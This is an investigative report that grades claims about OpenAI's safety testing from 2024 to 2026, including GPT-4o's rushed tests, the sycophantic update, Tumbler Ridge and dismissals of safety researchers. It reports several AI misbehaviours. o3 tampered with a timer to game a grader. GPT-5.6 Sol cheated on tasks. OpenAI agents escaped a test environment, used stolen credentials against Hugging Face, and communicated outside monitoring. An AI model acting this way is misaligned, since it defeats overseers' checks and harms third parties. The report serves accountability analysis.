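OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which could take in text, images, audio and video, on 13 May 2024, two days before Leike resigned. It was the first major model OpenAI had to test under its Preparedness Framework, the rules for severe risks it had published the previous December. In July, unnamed insiders told The Washington Post that the company had hurried through those tests in a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen.

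| Part | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fitted the final tests for severe risks into about a week | Confirmed | Its own representative agreed |
| Staff received party invitations before testing began | Contested | Unnamed sources only |
| OpenAI chose the date to upstage Google | Contested | OpenAI denies it |
| OpenAI broke the Preparedness Framework | Contested | Accounts differ on whether it finished the tests |
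| A test after launch rated the model above "medium" for persuasion | Confirmed | OpenAI acknowledged the higher ratings |
| The release was unsafe | Contested | OpenAI rejects that later test |

### From April to August

Some testing began well before the launch. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's published account of its tests, reports that outside red teamers began attacking unfinished versions of the model in early March to find its faults. More than 100 had taken part by late June. They concentrated on the model's voice features, which OpenAI held back from the May launch.

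The tests for severe risks had a tighter schedule. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which runs them, told the Post that he realized in April how little time there would be. He spoke to company leaders, including Murati, and they agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. According to the Post, the team began "dry runs" a few weeks before the launch so it could start testing as soon as it had the final model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews the results, to expect limited time to read them.

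The team then ran the final tests, and OpenAI launched the model the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. The Post's article appeared in July. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch.

### The single week

Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the new tests. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Employees had complained about the schedule at the time, and many were dismayed that OpenAI seemed to treat its new rules as an afterthought.

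OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had carried out extensive internal and external tests, as it had promised the White House in 2023, and had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them. The preparedness representative said that a week was enough to complete the tests and that top executives had fully supported his team. But he agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and called it "just not the best way to do it". He said his team had told itself, "Let's not do it again", and was rethinking its whole approach.

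His concession confirms the short schedule. The Post did not name him either, but he was speaking for the team that ran the tests and had no reason to make its work sound hurried. Held, who gave her name, said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in the future, which suggests the schedule had been tight. The claim that the team "failed" is a judgment about the same week, and no document could confirm or refute it.

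The Post also quoted Saunders, the former OpenAI researcher, who had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work before product launches. He resigned in February, so he could not have seen the GPT-4o tests himself. His remark makes the insiders' account more believable but adds no evidence about that week.

#### One week or nine days

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, gave a different figure that October, citing a source who said that the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the launch date. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, repeated the figure in the same magazine three weeks later. He apparently relied on his colleagues' reporting, so the figure still seems to come from one person.

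Both durations could be right. The Post was describing the tests under the Preparedness Framework, whereas the nine days were for "safety assessments", which may have included other checks or the time it took to write up the results. The two figures could also describe the same period. The launch fell on a Monday, so the nine days before it consisted of one working week and the weekends on either side. The Post's figure may leave out the weekends, though this is only a guess.

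Anyone who worked 20 hours a day for nine days would have put in 180 hours, equal to four and a half ordinary working weeks. That would help explain how the team got through so much. But few people could have kept it up every day, and exhausted testers miss things. Longer hours also can't speed up some tests. In one study of the model's voice, for example, OpenAI questioned participants again after a week to see whether the model's influence had lasted. It didn't need to finish that study by May because it wasn't yet releasing the voice features, but a similar study of the text version would have taken most of the available time.

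Neither figure covers all the testing. OpenAI wrote that it had tested the model throughout its development and finished with a "final sweep" before launch. This is compatible with the insiders' account, since the representative himself said that his team had already tested an earlier version. Those tests would have shown the team roughly what to expect. But GPT-4o may have changed afterward, so OpenAI had to test the final version to know what it was about to release.

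### The party and the fallback plan

The Post reported that, before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to celebrate the model at one of its San Francisco offices. One of the newspaper's sources complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The claim is contested because only unnamed people have made it, though neither Held nor the preparedness representative is quoted as disputing it. It would be easy to check, since many employees must have received the invitation, which presumably had a date on it.

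OpenAI meant to launch the older version if the newest one failed its tests, so it could reasonably expect to have something to celebrate either way. Planning the party before the results were in therefore does not necessarily mean the company had decided to ignore them. The invitation may still have affected the testers, who would have known that colleagues were waiting to celebrate the model they were supposed to be ready to reject.

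The only source for the plan is one unnamed representative, whose account needs the same caution as the insiders' claims. An email from April setting out the plan would help OpenAI's case considerably, especially if it listed the results that would count as alarming. If nobody had decided that in advance, the team would have had to argue about it in the last days before a launch, with a strong incentive to call a borderline result acceptable. The plan also could work only for problems the team found in time.

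### Why the date did not move

According to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI knew that Google would announce new AI features at its conference on 14 May and wanted to draw attention away from them. One source said safety teams "pleaded" with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she told them the date could not change. The same source called the testing "definitely rushed", and another said the launch was chaotic even by OpenAI's standards.

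OpenAI denied this account and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with what its preparedness representative had told the Post. If the company had been waiting until the model was ready, the team would not have needed to plan in April for a shortage of time in May. The representative's account supports the claim that OpenAI set the date first. It doesn't show that OpenAI chose the date because of Google, although a launch the day before Google's biggest event is unlikely to be a coincidence.

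Murati's reported refusal is less surprising if the fallback plan was real, because she may have thought it made a delay unnecessary. She had agreed to the plan a few weeks earlier. By her own testimony, she had also insisted on a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo the year before, so she did not routinely dismiss such checks.

Held's promise of more time is hard to check because she gave no number of days. Four months after GPT-4o, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model built for harder reasoning problems. A source told Kahn and colleagues that many teams under Murati thought it was not ready and that OpenAI overruled them because Altman wanted to impress investors. Two members of the board's safety committee, Kolter and the retired general Paul Nakasone, replied that the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations". The article doesn't give the length of o1's testing,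 so the dispute can't show whether OpenAI kept the promise. Insiders later alleged that some models in 2025 got even less testing time than GPT-4o.

### Whether OpenAI broke the framework

The framework sets no minimum testing time, so OpenAI would have broken it only by skipping a required test or by releasing a model that scored above "medium" after safeguards.

The main evidence for a missing test is Kahn and colleagues' report that OpenAI had not "entirely concluded or verified" its safety testing by the launch. The safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. The preparedness representative, however, said that a week was enough to complete the tests. The report and the representative may disagree only about whether the results had been checked. A team can finish running a test and still need several days to find out whether the software recorded the answers correctly or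 whether the human evaluators understood their instructions.

OpenAI could argue that the framework does not specify how thoroughly staff must verify a result before the company relies on it. A critic could reply that the rule against releasing a model scored "high" offers little protection if a provisional score is enough. Both arguments are reasonable, and the dates on which the team started, finished and checked each test would show how much they matter. Without those dates, the alleged breach remains contested.

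The Safety Advisory Group also had less time than it might have wanted. OpenAI's framework included a fast track for the group, but it was meant for emergencies in which a severe risk develops quickly, and a launch date doesn't qualify. But the framework set no minimum time for an ordinary review. According to the system card, the group reviewed the results and recommended rating the model borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else. A hurried review met the written rule unless the group made its recommendation after the launch, and the system card doesn't date the recommendation.

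OpenAI had also promised independent audits of its test results. The outside organizations METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-4o only after the text version was public. This probably didn't break the promise, because the framework lets the advisory group decide when audits happen, and OpenAI presented the two organizations' work as an additional check. But nobody outside the company is known to have checked the ratings during the one week when a bad result could have stopped the release. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher then at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, told the Post that the public had "no meaningful assurances" that companies were faithfully following their internal policies.

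### The system card as evidence

OpenAI's published results make it easier to judge whether a longer test would have changed the ratings:

| Risk | Rating | An example of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Solved 19% of high-school hacking challenges, no college ones and 1% of professional ones |
| Biological threats | Low | Scored 69% on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge |
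| Persuasion | Medium | Beat professional human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons |
| Model autonomy | Low | Failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources |

The hacking and autonomy results were so weak that a few more weeks of testing would probably not have raised the ratings to "high". METR's later work supports this. METR gave GPT-4o 86 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general computer use, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4 in the abilities an AI would need to act on its own. Apollo Research looked for signs of scheming, which it defines as an AI gaming its overseers to achieve a goal, and judged GPT-4o unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

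The biology rating is based on more elaborate testing. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about making a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse such requests. The framework calls for this kind of worst-case test, and the evaluators were probably booked for it. This work suggests that the team took the process seriously despite the schedule. But a score of 69% is harder for an outsider to interpret than repeated failures, so this rating depends more on OpenAI's judgment.

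The card is less useful for reconstructing what OpenAI knew on 13 May. It combines results from before and after the launch, and it does not give the length of the final sweep. A reader cannot tell whether OpenAI hurried through tests in May and then completed or repeated them over the summer. The later testing would be good for safety, but it would also make the work before launch look more complete than it was.

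The web version of OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) also differs from the PDF, although both carry the same date. For a test of whether the model avoids unsafe answers, the PDF gives scores of 95% for text and 93% for audio, while the web page gives 99% and 100%. OpenAI may have corrected one version and forgotten the other. The test was not among those for severe risks, so the mismatch does not affect the ratings, but it shows that a company's own summary can contain mistakes that outsiders cannot resolve.

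In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI promised to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release" and listed GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o's system card came out almost three months after the model's release, so a reader who thought the testing inadequate could not object before people started using the model.

### The later persuasion test

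Sometime after the launch, a safety researcher at OpenAI found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion, according to one of Kahn and colleagues' sources. The researcher told others internally that the model might deserve a "high" rating. OpenAI answered that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk. This response confirms that the higher ratings existed, but whether they were correct is contested.

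The framework sets the two ratings far apart. A model is rated "medium" if it can write something about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and "high" if it is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". The framework gives no example of one, but the term presumably refers to a person who can sway a national election.

The published results are far below that level. For the text version, OpenAI compared how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on political topics with how much articles by professional writers did. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, though it did better in those 3 comparisons out of 12. For the voice version, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in American states without close Senate races. Recordings of the model had 78% of the effect of human recordings, and conversations with it had 65% of the effect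 of conversations with a person. Hardly any effect remained a week later.

OpenAI had also set its thresholds before it saw the results, which made it harder to adjust them in the model's favor. A flaw in the later test is therefore a plausible explanation, because a model about as persuasive as a professional writer would have to be much more persuasive to reach "high".

But the researcher may have found a better way to bring out the model's abilities. The same model can be much more persuasive with a good prompt than with a poor one, and the framework required staff to look for the worst case, so a result that came from better prompting would be valid. OpenAI's reply, as Kahn and colleagues report it, does not describe what was wrong with the test, so outsiders can't tell whether the test was flawed or the prompting was better. An independent audit of the two methods could have settled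 the matter, and the framework allowed the advisory group, the company's leaders or the board to request one.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available. That was permissible if the later test was flawed, but a clear violation if the test was sound and the company had no adequate safeguard in place.

OpenAI also said it was confident in its assessment because hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. That is reasonable evidence against risks that would cause visible damage, such as a wave of cyberattacks. It is much weaker evidence about persuasion, because people whose political views shift after talking to a chatbot may not notice, and would be unlikely to tell OpenAI if they did.

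The question would no longer arise under the current framework, because OpenAI dropped persuasion from it in April 2025. Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above "low". Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the change.

### Whether the release was unsafe

The Post's sources complained about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, but many of the employees dismayed by the process expected the model to pass, so they were not necessarily saying that it was dangerous. The published results suggest that they were right to expect a pass, at least on hacking and autonomy. They could still reasonably worry about the company using the same schedule for a more capable model.

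Later complaints about GPT-4o concern a different kind of harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model after users found that it flattered them excessively, as described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, and went back to a version from November 2024. Both versions were newer than the one tested before the launch, so the episode is weak evidence about the week of testing in May. The tests for severe risks also did not measure flattery, so a longer round of the same tests would probably not have found it.

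Plaintiffs in seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 link the original release more directly to harm. The suits concern six adults and a teenager, four of whom died by suicide. According to the Japanese incident tracker 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), which cites the Associated Press, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was overly flattering and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints. The tracker lists the suits as ongoing.

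OpenAI knew of a related risk by August 2024. It wrote in the system card that early testers had sometimes spoken to the model as if they had a bond with it, saying things like "This is our last day together." It added that these cases seemed harmless but needed further study. This is weaker than a warning that the model might manipulate vulnerable people, and the card does not report such a warning. If the plaintiffs obtain OpenAI's internal messages from the spring of 2024, those could show whether anyone gave one before the launch, and perhaps when the team finished its tests.

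## 2025: Shorter tests and overruled concerns at OpenAI

After rushing GPT-4o through its safety tests in May 2024, OpenAI said it would allow more time in future. But in April 2025, eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and others outside testers, told the Financial Times that they now had days to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. Former staff also alleged that OpenAI had skipped tests it had promised and had run others on earlier versions of its models than the ones it released.

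Two more disputes from 2025 were about warnings rather than testing time. OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, although some testers had doubts about it. The company also decided not to tell the police about a user who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

| Part | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing shrank from months to days or weeks | Confirmed | OpenAI's system cards |
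| Some testers had under a week with o3 | Contested | Unnamed sources only; METR had 15 days |
| OpenAI left out promised tests on specially trained versions | Contested | No published results, but no admission |
| Testers examined earlier versions than the released ones | Confirmed | OpenAI's system cards |
| The differences between versions mattered | Contested | OpenAI calls them nearly identical |
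| ChatGPT update: testers raised a concern | Confirmed | OpenAI's own review |
| OpenAI overruled them | Confirmed | The same review |
| Heeding them would have prevented serious harm | Contested | No known injury from those few days |
| Tumbler Ridge: staff raised the idea of calling the police | Confirmed | OpenAI's statement |
| Leaders overruled staff who urged it | Contested | Unnamed sources, and retellings that differ |
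| A call would have prevented the shooting | Contested | Nobody knows what the police would have done |

### Days instead of months

The newspaper's sources said some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released that month. One current tester called this "reckless" and said it was a time to be "more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) relays that testers had found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months, so a test of a few days might have missed them.

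miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the access times that companies and testers have published. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, but the figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 come from OpenAI's own system cards.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various experts | OpenAI began recruiting them in August 2022 |
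| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These dates confirm the main claim. About seven months passed between when OpenAI first recruited outside experts for GPT-4 and when it released the model, though few of those experts can have had access the whole time. Microsoft was also trying GPT-4 on Bing users in India during those months, so the long schedule did not keep the model away from the public.

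The decline was not steady, however. METR had only six days with o1-preview, seven months before the newspaper's story, but OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* says METR's work on o3 spanned 15 days. This makes "under a week" the least well-supported detail in the story. Apollo Research, the security firm Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes also tested o3, and one of them may well have had six days. OpenAI described Apollo's findings without saying how long Apollo had. The card also doesn't say how long OpenAI's own staff had, so nothing published can confirm what the staff among the eight sources said about their own testing time.

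METR's 15 days with o3 included 10 or 11 business days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 for most evaluations of this kind, but it was published in July 2025, after o3's release, so OpenAI did not breach it. Of the models in the table released since 2024, only GPT-5 came close to this standard, because METR received the first version of the model exactly four weeks before its release.

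Other companies also gave testers little time. In February 2026, Britain's institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of that model because designing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the cost of compute were making work harder for outside testers in general.

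### The case for automated tests

Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, told the Financial Times that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule partly to automated testing.

This is a good argument for tests with clear right answers. In one test of o3's hacking skills, OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each of more than 100 challenges. A computer can run and score these 1,600-plus attempts much faster than people can. OpenAI also ran such tests on intermediate versions during training and repeated them on the launch candidates, so the time between a finished model and its release understates how much testing was done. The results were also fairly reassuring. According to OpenAI's summary, METR did not think its results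 showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, and Apollo thought o3's scheming was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

But automation speeds up running a test more than it speeds up interpreting the result. METR asked o3 to make a program run faster, and in 5 of 24 attempts the model tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time. An automatic grader that relied on the timer would have given this an excellent score, so someone had to notice that the score was too high to be real.

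The problem has since become worse. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement, and faster computers would not have helped it choose between them.

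### Tests on specially trained versions

Steven Adler, who according to Lawfare previously led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, had a different complaint, that a company can underestimate a model by testing only the version it plans to sell. That version may do badly on a biology test because it refuses to answer, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI has trained not to refuse. Adler wanted companies to also train a version on, say, biological weapons tasks, to find out how capable someone determined to misuse the model could make it.

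OpenAI had promised to do this in its first Preparedness Framework. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler called the commitment "truly laudable" and noted that no other company had made it. After reviewing OpenAI's public reports, he concluded that "it is not clear that OpenAI is in fact following through". Kokotajlo commented that when his team began this kind of testing in 2022, he had warned that it would be "worse than useless" unless such training eventually became an important part of it. His colleagues had agreed that it would.

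The Financial Times made a stronger claim, reporting that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models. The Decoder found that OpenAI mentioned training GPT-4o for one biology task in its report on o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, but gave no such results for newer models.

OpenAI replied that there was no agreed standard for this kind of training and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. No standard existed, but OpenAI had set this requirement for itself. It could have settled the dispute by naming a newer model it had tested this way, but no published account of its reply includes one.

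The o3 system card only partly addresses the complaint. It includes results for a helpful-only version of o3, which show how much the choice of version can matter. On questions about the stages of making a biological threat, this version scored above 20% in every category, while the versions intended for launch refused every question about operational planning. On a test of fixing laboratory procedures, a helpful-only o3 with web access was the only model to beat the median expert's score of 42%.

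Both results come from a model that had stopped refusing, not one given extra training in biology. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have put them at the High threshold, so extra training might have been enough to change the rating. OpenAI acknowledged that its results were a lower bound and that more training might bring out more ability. It also wrote that it had used "custom post-training" and gave the helpful-only version as an example, so it may have tested other versions that it didn't describe. The claim is contested for that reason, though the published evidence favors Adler.

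OpenAI did run such a test four months later. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained them to "intentionally maximize their bio and cyber capabilities". METR (2025) reviewed the method for the larger model and sent OpenAI 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, so such a test need not delay a release by months. OpenAI had a stronger reason to test these models than o3-mini, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can give it the same training. The test shows that OpenAI could keep its promise, but not what it did with o1 or o3-mini.

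### Tests on earlier versions

A former technical employee told the Financial Times that OpenAI was testing checkpoints from partway through training and then releasing a different version, which the employee called bad practice. OpenAI's documents confirm that this happened. METR tested earlier checkpoints of both GPT-4.5 and o3. The government institutes US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the model they tested before release as "a version of" o1.

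*Top AI labs aren't doing enough to ensure AI is safe* (Kahn, 2024) raised the same problem four months before the Financial Times did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had pointed out that, by OpenAI's own admission, its system card for o1 did not reflect the version it released. A member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" said that preparing a 100-page safety report "has to be done in parallel with post training improvements". He added that any significantly more capable version would go through the tests again. Kahn replied that outsiders had to take roon's word for this, and that a drug company needs approval even to change the color of a pill.

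Roon had a point, because a company that restarted every test after each small improvement might never finish. OpenAI also told the Financial Times that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. For o3, it gave outside testers both early checkpoints and launch candidates. By June 2026, METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, and the model's unedited reasoning. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, had already said that greater access made its evaluation of GPT-5 more meaningful than earlier ones.

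METR does not present this access as public oversight. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, so its report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review.

It is disputed whether differences between the tested and released versions ever hid a danger, since nobody has published a comparison of the two for o1 or o3. Roon's assurance also covered only versions that were significantly more *capable*. A small change in training can make a model behave much worse while leaving its abilities almost unchanged, as OpenAI discovered about two weeks after the Financial Times story.

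### The update that flattered users

OpenAI regularly retrains the model behind ChatGPT without changing its name. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

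The following Friday, OpenAI published a review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, a model's answers receive scores, and the model learns to give answers that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

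#### What the testers said

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves, said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI said it had to choose between these good results and the testers' subjective doubts. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". OpenAI's account confirms that testers raised a concern and that the company overruled them.

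The testers' warning was about changes in tone and style, which is vaguer than some retellings suggest. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged flattery. The company had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o "for a while" but did not require models to pass a test for it before release. Adler wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests", and OpenAI's review supports this claim.

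Individual staff members publicly explained what had gone wrong technically. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, as saying the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer there, blamed a system message with unintended effects. Neither said in these remarks how strongly the testers had objected or who decided to launch.

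The newsletter Interconnects defended that decision, arguing that models often seem strange during development, that it can be hard to say why, and that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the human testers. Knowing how often testers had called a model "off" when it later turned out to be fine would help decide between these views. Launching was reasonable if they had done so before every second release, but if they hardly ever had, their doubts should have stopped the launch. OpenAI's review did not give this figure.

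Either way, the episode weakens Heidecke's case for automation, because human testers noticed something the automated tests had missed. OpenAI seems to have accepted this, since it promised to block future launches over behavior problems even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good.

#### Whether heeding them would have prevented harm

Withholding the April update to GPT-4o would have spared users a few days of flattery. OpenAI acknowledged that such flattery can raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior, and some users must have asked ChatGPT for personal advice that weekend. But nobody has shown that the update seriously injured anyone. The California lawsuits over GPT-4o blame its original release, almost a year earlier. If the plaintiffs are right, the larger problem began with that release, and withholding the update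 would not have solved it.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia, spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged the account, and the company banned it that month but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge that killed eight people and injured 27.

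The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed the posts in 2025. Some thought the posts might point to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, as The Decoder relays. OpenAI confirmed part of this in February 2026. It said it had investigated the account for signs of possible violent intentions and that staff had considered referring it to law enforcement, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*.

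#### Who decided against calling the police

OpenAI's statement confirms that employees raised the idea of a referral, but not that leaders rejected their advice. Summaries of the Journal's report differ on who made the decision. According to the Standard, some employees urged leaders to alert the authorities, and the leaders decided against it. According to Fortune (2026), the dozen employees debated whether to do so and "ultimately decided not to". If Fortune's version is right, some employees lost an argument with colleagues rather than being overruled by managers. Both summaries rely on the Journal and its sources, so repeating either version adds no evidence. A dated message from a manager stating the decision would settle the question.

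OpenAI said that the account had not met its threshold for a referral, a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". There are good reasons for a high threshold. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by August 2025. If only one in a million wrote something this alarming each week, OpenAI would have 700 cases a week to judge. Many would involve novelists, gamers or angry people with no plan to hurt anyone, and an unexpected police visit can also do harm. However, according to the Journal, about a dozen employees had discussed this account, so it had already stood out from routine alerts.

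The company has since changed its position. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* quotes a letter, sent after company representatives met Canadian ministers, in which an OpenAI executive, O'Leary, wrote that the company would report the same account to the police if it found it now. In April 2026 Altman apologized to the town for "the harm and irreversible loss your community has suffered". In the letter, OpenAI comes close to conceding that the employees who wanted to call the police had the better judgment. The letter does not show that anyone broke the rules in force in June 2025, so the fault may have been in the rules themselves.

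#### Whether a call would have prevented the shooting

The attack came almost eight months after the ban. A call to the police in June would have prevented it only if they had taken the report seriously, found Van Rootselaar and had legal grounds to do something that still made a difference the following February. They might have taken away weapons or arranged psychiatric care, or they might have closed the file after one conversation.

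The ban accomplished little. eWeek's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account afterward. This strengthens the case for a referral to police, because their investigation would not have depended on keeping Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. The RCMP said in February that it was going through Van Rootselaar's devices and online activity, which may show when the planning began. If it began in the winter, officers who visited in June might have found little to act on.

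## 2026: New claims at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

The grades for the 2026 claims are provisional because companies, courts and outside evaluators have had little time to produce evidence. Most of the claims are graded "contested" rather than "open" because the two sides already contradict each other or only unnamed sources support the claim.

| Part | Provisional grade | What settled it, or would |
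|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff warned executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in | Contested | A dated message containing the warning |
| Contact with outside safety groups was a reason for dismissing two researchers | Contested | Notes of the dismissal meetings |
| Three dismissed researchers had kept to OpenAI's rules on sensitive information | Contested | The rules in force, and what the three shared |
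| OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety first | Contested | Messages among the executives who decided |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: many staff doubt that their strongest models can be released safely | Contested | An anonymous staff survey |
| OpenAI's newer models are harder to monitor | Confirmed | OpenAI's own paper on GPT-6 Astra |
| The strongest internal models hide their reasoning or invent cover stories | Contested | Test transcripts that outsiders can read |
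| Executives will choose profits over safety | Open | Their decisions when a valuable model fails its tests |
| xAI: two or three people worked on safety for most of 2025 | Contested | A staff list with job descriptions |
| Safety had no real standing at xAI | Contested | Records of who could block a launch |

Two resignations at Anthropic have no row, because the warnings that came with them were too general to grade.

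### The warning before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Hugging Face announced the breach first, although ABC News credits OpenAI with revealing the incident. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) says that OpenAI disclosed its part only afterward. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, adds that the company took a week to realize its own models were responsible. These accounts are consistent if Hugging Face reported a break-in by an unknown attacker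 and OpenAI then identified the attacker.

Two OpenAI employees had allegedly warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats repeated this New York Times account in a letter to Altman dated 29 October. They complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its reply to an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar, who led the group.

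OpenAI has admitted that its monitoring did not cover all the training and inference in which models used tools. Not For Private Gain reports, citing OpenAI researchers, that the agents had been communicating since 12 May on an internal message board, which stayed up until early July. Three days after it was erased, the agents found another way to communicate. The gap in monitoring lasted for weeks and was of the kind the employees allegedly described.

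That makes the story of the warning more believable but doesn't confirm it. Neither the newspaper's report nor OpenAI's failure to mention the warnings in its letter is an admission. An email or chat message from the spring of 2026 would settle whether the warning was given and how the executives answered. It would also be unusually strong evidence of an insider's foresight, because the warning identified a specific weakness before it caused a specific failure.

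OpenAI has provided some evidence that better monitoring would have helped. On the day of the Democrats' letter, it said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. That would have been plenty of time to shut down a test. However, engineers who build a monitor after an attack know what to look for, and if the monitor also raises hundreds of false alarms a day, staff might not have acted on the warning. OpenAI could make the result more convincing by publishing the false alarm rate.

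### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed the story that evening. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager who helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

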